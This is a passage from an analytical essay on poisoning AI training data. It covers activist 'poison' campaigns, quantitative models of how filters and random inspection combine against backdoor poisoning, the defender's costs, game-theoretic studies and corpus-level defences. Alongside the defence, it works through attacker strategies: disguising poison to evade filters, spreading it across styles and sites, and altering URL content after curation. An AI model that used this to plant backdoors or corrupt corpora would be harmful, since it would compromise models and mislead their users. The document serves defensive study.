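Some people now try to poison training data openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 by people who consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. It gives website owners faulty data, including code with logic errors, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. According to Landymore, nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or whether developers could easily filter out the material. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, public code filters passed most of the output from one such service. This suggests that the material could enter a corpus, but not that it would damage a model.

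AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Coordinated posts led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state for a time that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on current web pages, so the episode isn't evidence that the posts affected any model's training. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it was clearly satire. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that aims to make future AI systems less useful. As of October 2026, no known study had shown that any of these campaigns changed a trained model.

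General damage of this kind probably depends on the poisoning rate, so an attacker would need a lot of poisoned text to cause it in a large corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens takes 10 billion tokens, and more if the developer filters some out. A program could generate that much text, but the attacker would also need enough websites to publish it.

### How a filter makes inspection more effective

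Suppose a backdoor needs $k$ poisoned documents to survive a filter with recall $R$. On average, a share $1-R$ of the poison survives, so the attacker must place

$$K = \frac{k}{1-R}$$

documents. If inspectors also read $m$ documents chosen at random from the $n$ in the raw corpus, their chance of seeing at least one poison sample is about $1 - e^{-mK/n}$. The table uses the illustrative corpus of 260 million documents and a backdoor that needs 250:

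| Filter recall | Poison the attacker must place | Chance that 100,000 inspections include any | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 9% | 3.1 million |
| 90% | 2,500 | 62% | 310,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | over 99.9% | 31,000 |

If the attacker places only 250 documents to avoid the extra risk of discovery, the 90% filter leaves about 25 and the backdoor probably fails. The filter and the inspections therefore work better together than alone.

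The defender gains even more by inspecting the documents that the filter flags. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, those would include 2,250 poison samples and about 260,000 clean documents. Reading 350 of them at random would take about six hours, at a minute each, and give a 95% chance of finding poison. If the attacker had placed only 250 documents, the defender would have to read 3,500 for the same chance.

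The attacker would need somewhat more than $k/(1-R)$ documents, because how many survive varies by chance. With 2,500 documents and 90% recall, the chance that at least 250 survive is about even. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 2,760 documents.

### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that the filter removes each poison document independently. Real poison documents often resemble one another, so a filter that catches one may catch them all. In the extreme case, the filter has a 90% chance of removing every document in a given style and a 10% chance of removing none. More copies in the same style then don't help, so the attacker has to try different styles. Ten styles with 250 documents each give a 65% chance that at least one style gets through ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). A 95% chance takes 29 styles and 7,250 documents, compared with 2,760 documents under independent removal.

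Inspectors may also fail to recognise poison samples when they read them. If they recognise only one in ten, the 62% in the table falls back to 9%, which cancels the benefit of the filter. They may also flag clean documents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 inspections would produce about 100 false reports for someone to investigate, along with one poison sample on average if the attacker had placed 2,500.

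The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker ignores the filter. Suppose the attacker rewrites the poison so that the filter catches 20% of it instead of 90%. About 313 documents are then enough, and the chance that 100,000 inspections include any falls from 62% to 11%. The disguise may make each document less effective, however. If a disguised document has a fraction $e$ of the original's effect and the filter's recall against it is $R'$, the attacker must place $k/\big(e(1-R')\big)$ documents. The disguise reduces the number needed only if

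$$e > \frac{1-R}{1-R'}.$$

In this example, a disguise helps the attacker unless it removes more than seven-eighths of each document's effect. Wan and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much a disguise can remove. In them, 400 poison samples with correct labels had less effect than 100 with false labels, apparently on the same model, so each correctly labelled sample had less than a quarter of the effect of a falsely labelled one.

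An attacker may also be able to make up for fewer poisoned samples with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik warn that an audit based on linear models will underestimate such an attacker, because a model that learns features responds to a weaker trigger. By their formula, if one in 10,000 source-class samples is poisoned, clean accuracy is 93% and the target is 90% attack success, a linear model would need a trigger about 13 times stronger than a feature-learning model would. An auditor looking only for triggers that strong would miss the attack. The ratio is an extrapolation, because the lowest poisoning rate they tested was one in 100.

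### The defender's costs

More filtering and inspection reduce the risk of an attack but cost more. A simple version of the defender's objective is to minimise

$$J = q\,H\,S + v\,F\,n + c_f\,n + c_i\,m.$$

The first term is the expected harm, which is the product of the chance $q$ that someone attacks, the harm $H$ of a successful attack, and the chance $S$ that an attack succeeds without discovery. The second is the value of the lost clean data, where $F$ is the filter's false-positive rate and $v$ is the value of one document. The last two terms are the computation for the filter, at $c_f$ per document, and the inspectors' work, at $c_i$ per document.

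The terms depend on each other because a filter with higher recall usually has a higher false-positive rate. If suspicion scores followed the bell curves used earlier for the illustrative filter, the trade-off would look like this:

| Filter recall | Clean documents lost | Poison the attacker must place |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 260,000 (0.1%) | 2,500 |
| 99% | 5 million (1.9%) | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 25 million (9.5%) | 250,000 |

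Writing more poison costs the attacker very little. At the price reported for the false vaccine articles, 25,000 such articles would cost about $63. Publishing them where a crawler will collect them costs more and also increases the risk of discovery.

The best recall depends on how many documents a likely attacker can place. An attacker limited to 10,000 documents can expect 250 to survive only if the recall is at most 97.5%. A recall well above that stops this attacker almost completely, but going from 99% to 99.9% discards another 20 million clean documents for little further protection. The higher recall would matter only against an attacker who can place more documents.

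A defender can use the same objective to decide whether inspection is worth its cost. Reading 100,000 documents at a minute each takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly $50,000 at $30 an hour. If this has a 62% chance of finding and stopping an attack, it pays for itself when the expected harm $qH$ exceeds about $80,000. With a 1% chance of an attack, the harm would have to exceed $8 million. Reading 350 flagged documents costs $175 and has a better chance of success, so a defender would normally start there. Random inspection is still useful against poison that the filter doesn't flag.

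### Who moves first

Steinhardt and colleagues define a game in which the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm before choosing the poison, and the defender then trains on the clean and poisoned data together. They argue that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

Developers of open web corpora publish their filters, so an attacker can write poison to get past them. But once a crawler has archived a page, the attacker can't change that copy, and a developer can search it years later with better methods. A defender may benefit from keeping some tests private or adding new ones after collecting the data. Even an attacker who knows there will be random inspections won't know which documents the inspectors will read.

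An attacker can poison a dataset that distributes only web addresses by changing the content after the curator has seen it, unless downloaders check hashes to confirm that it hasn't changed.

### Published game models

An attacker who knows the filter's cutoff does best by placing poison just within it, but a defender who knows where the poison lies can remove it with a slightly stricter cutoff, so each side would keep changing its choice in response to the other. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proves that its version of this game has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices, and proposes that the defender choose a filter strength at random with carefully set probabilities.

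Choosing defences at random helps less if the attacker can prepare for all of them. Suppose two filters each remove a different style of poison completely, and the developer can run only one. Choosing by coin toss stops half of the attacks that use a single style. But an attacker who places 250 documents in each style will succeed whichever filter the developer picks, so randomising only doubles the number of documents the attacker needs.

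*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) models a backdoor attack on an image classifier as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The trigger is a faint pattern laid over pictures that keep their correct labels. The payoff, estimated by simulation, combines accuracy on clean pictures with attack success. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Full strength is not always best for either side, because a strong attack gives the defender more information, while strong cleaning can damage ordinary pictures.

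*Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, a conference talk (Kallas, 2025), describes three versions of the game. In the simplest, the attacker chooses the trigger's strength and the defender chooses how strongly to clean the pictures. In the second, the attacker also chooses the poisoning rate, and the third gives both sides further control. According to Kallas, the best strategies generally avoid extremes. The payoffs come from small image experiments, so they don't show which settings are best for a language model. A zero-sum game also fits the costs above imperfectly, because an attacker planting a hidden backdoor gains nothing when the defender pays for inspections or discards clean text.

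*A game-theoretic approach to cost-aware backdoor attacks and defenses in deep learning* (2025), by Kallas, Carine Tannous and Hichem Faraoun, addresses costs more directly. Seddik and Seddik credit it with formalising the audit budget as a game.

*Audit Games* (2013) studies a more general problem, in which a defender can inspect only one of several targets and punishes any attack the audit finds. Punishment also lowers the defender's own payoff. Suppose a defender audits one of ten data suppliers at random. An attacker who would gain $g$ from undetected poison then has a 90% chance of that gain and a 10% chance of a penalty $x$, so the attack has a negative expected value only if $x > 9g$. A contract with a known supplier might include such a penalty, but someone posting anonymously on the web is unlikely to face one.

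Other studies consider attackers who adapt, or several attackers at once. *FedGame* argues that in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data, defences designed for an attacker with a fixed strategy are inadequate against one who adapts. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* finds that when several attackers try to backdoor the same model at once, their collective success rate tends to be low.

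### Limits on count and limits on rate

A larger corpus affects the two sides differently depending on whether an attack needs a fixed count or a fixed rate. Suppose the corpus grows tenfold while the filter keeps its 90% recall and the inspectors still read 100,000 documents:

| Corpus | What the attack needs | Poison the attacker must place | Chance that inspections include any |
|---|---|---|---|
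| 260 million documents | 250 surviving documents | 2,500 | 62% |
| 2.6 billion documents | the same count | 2,500 | 9% |
| 2.6 billion documents | the same rate | 25,000 | 62% |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set favours the attacker. When the set grows tenfold, the attacker needs no more poison, but the defender must filter ten times as many documents and inspect ten times as many for the same chance of discovery. If the attack instead needs a fixed share of the training set, the attacker must place ten times as much poison, and the same number of inspections works as well as before.

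Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence against a backdoor with a rare trigger, unless the new data pair the trigger with a normal response. It should work better against false claims about a particular subject, if the new text is about that subject. If poison makes up 9% of the text on a subject, doubling the clean text reduces its share to about 5%. A filter that removed 90% of the poison and no clean text would reduce it to 1%. Reaching 1% by adding text would take ten times as much clean text on the subject, which may not exist. Removing poison helps under both laws, as long as the filter doesn't remove a larger share of the clean text than of the poison.

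A developer can reduce the number of poisoned documents by limiting how many documents it accepts from each source. With a limit of ten per website, an attacker who has to place 2,500 needs 250 websites instead of one. But the limit would exclude most of the clean text from large sites, and an exception for trusted sites would leave Wikipedia open to the attack that Carlini and colleagues describe. A limit per website also doesn't separate an attacker on a forum from its other users. That would require a limit per account, and an attacker can open several accounts.

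Provenance records, which show where each document came from, let a developer remove everything from a source once inspectors find one poison sample there. This works best if all the poison came from one source. A limit per source makes the attacker spread the poison out, so each discovery exposes only ten documents. Inspectors might still find the others through a shared phrase, and 250 new websites with similar text might look suspicious.

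Deduplication removes repeated text, so an attacker can't reach the required count with copies of one document, but this gives little protection if varied poison works at least as well. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compared varied and repeated poison in statistical estimates of a treatment's effect. When added records made up 2% of the benchmark data, a varied set moved the estimate by a median of 0.647, compared with 0.242 for unlimited copies of one record. In a separate analysis of people who had stopped smoking, 16 added records could move an estimate of 3.40 kg by 1.34 to 1.48 kg. When at most five copies of a record were allowed, they could still move it by 1.12 to 1.21 kg. These results may not carry over to language models, but varied text takes little effort to produce, so an attacker could probably evade deduplication there as well.

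Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. If a similar rule applied to text and required five sites, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to make 1,250 placements, even if no filter removed any of them. But much ordinary text appears on only one site, and the developer would lose all of it.
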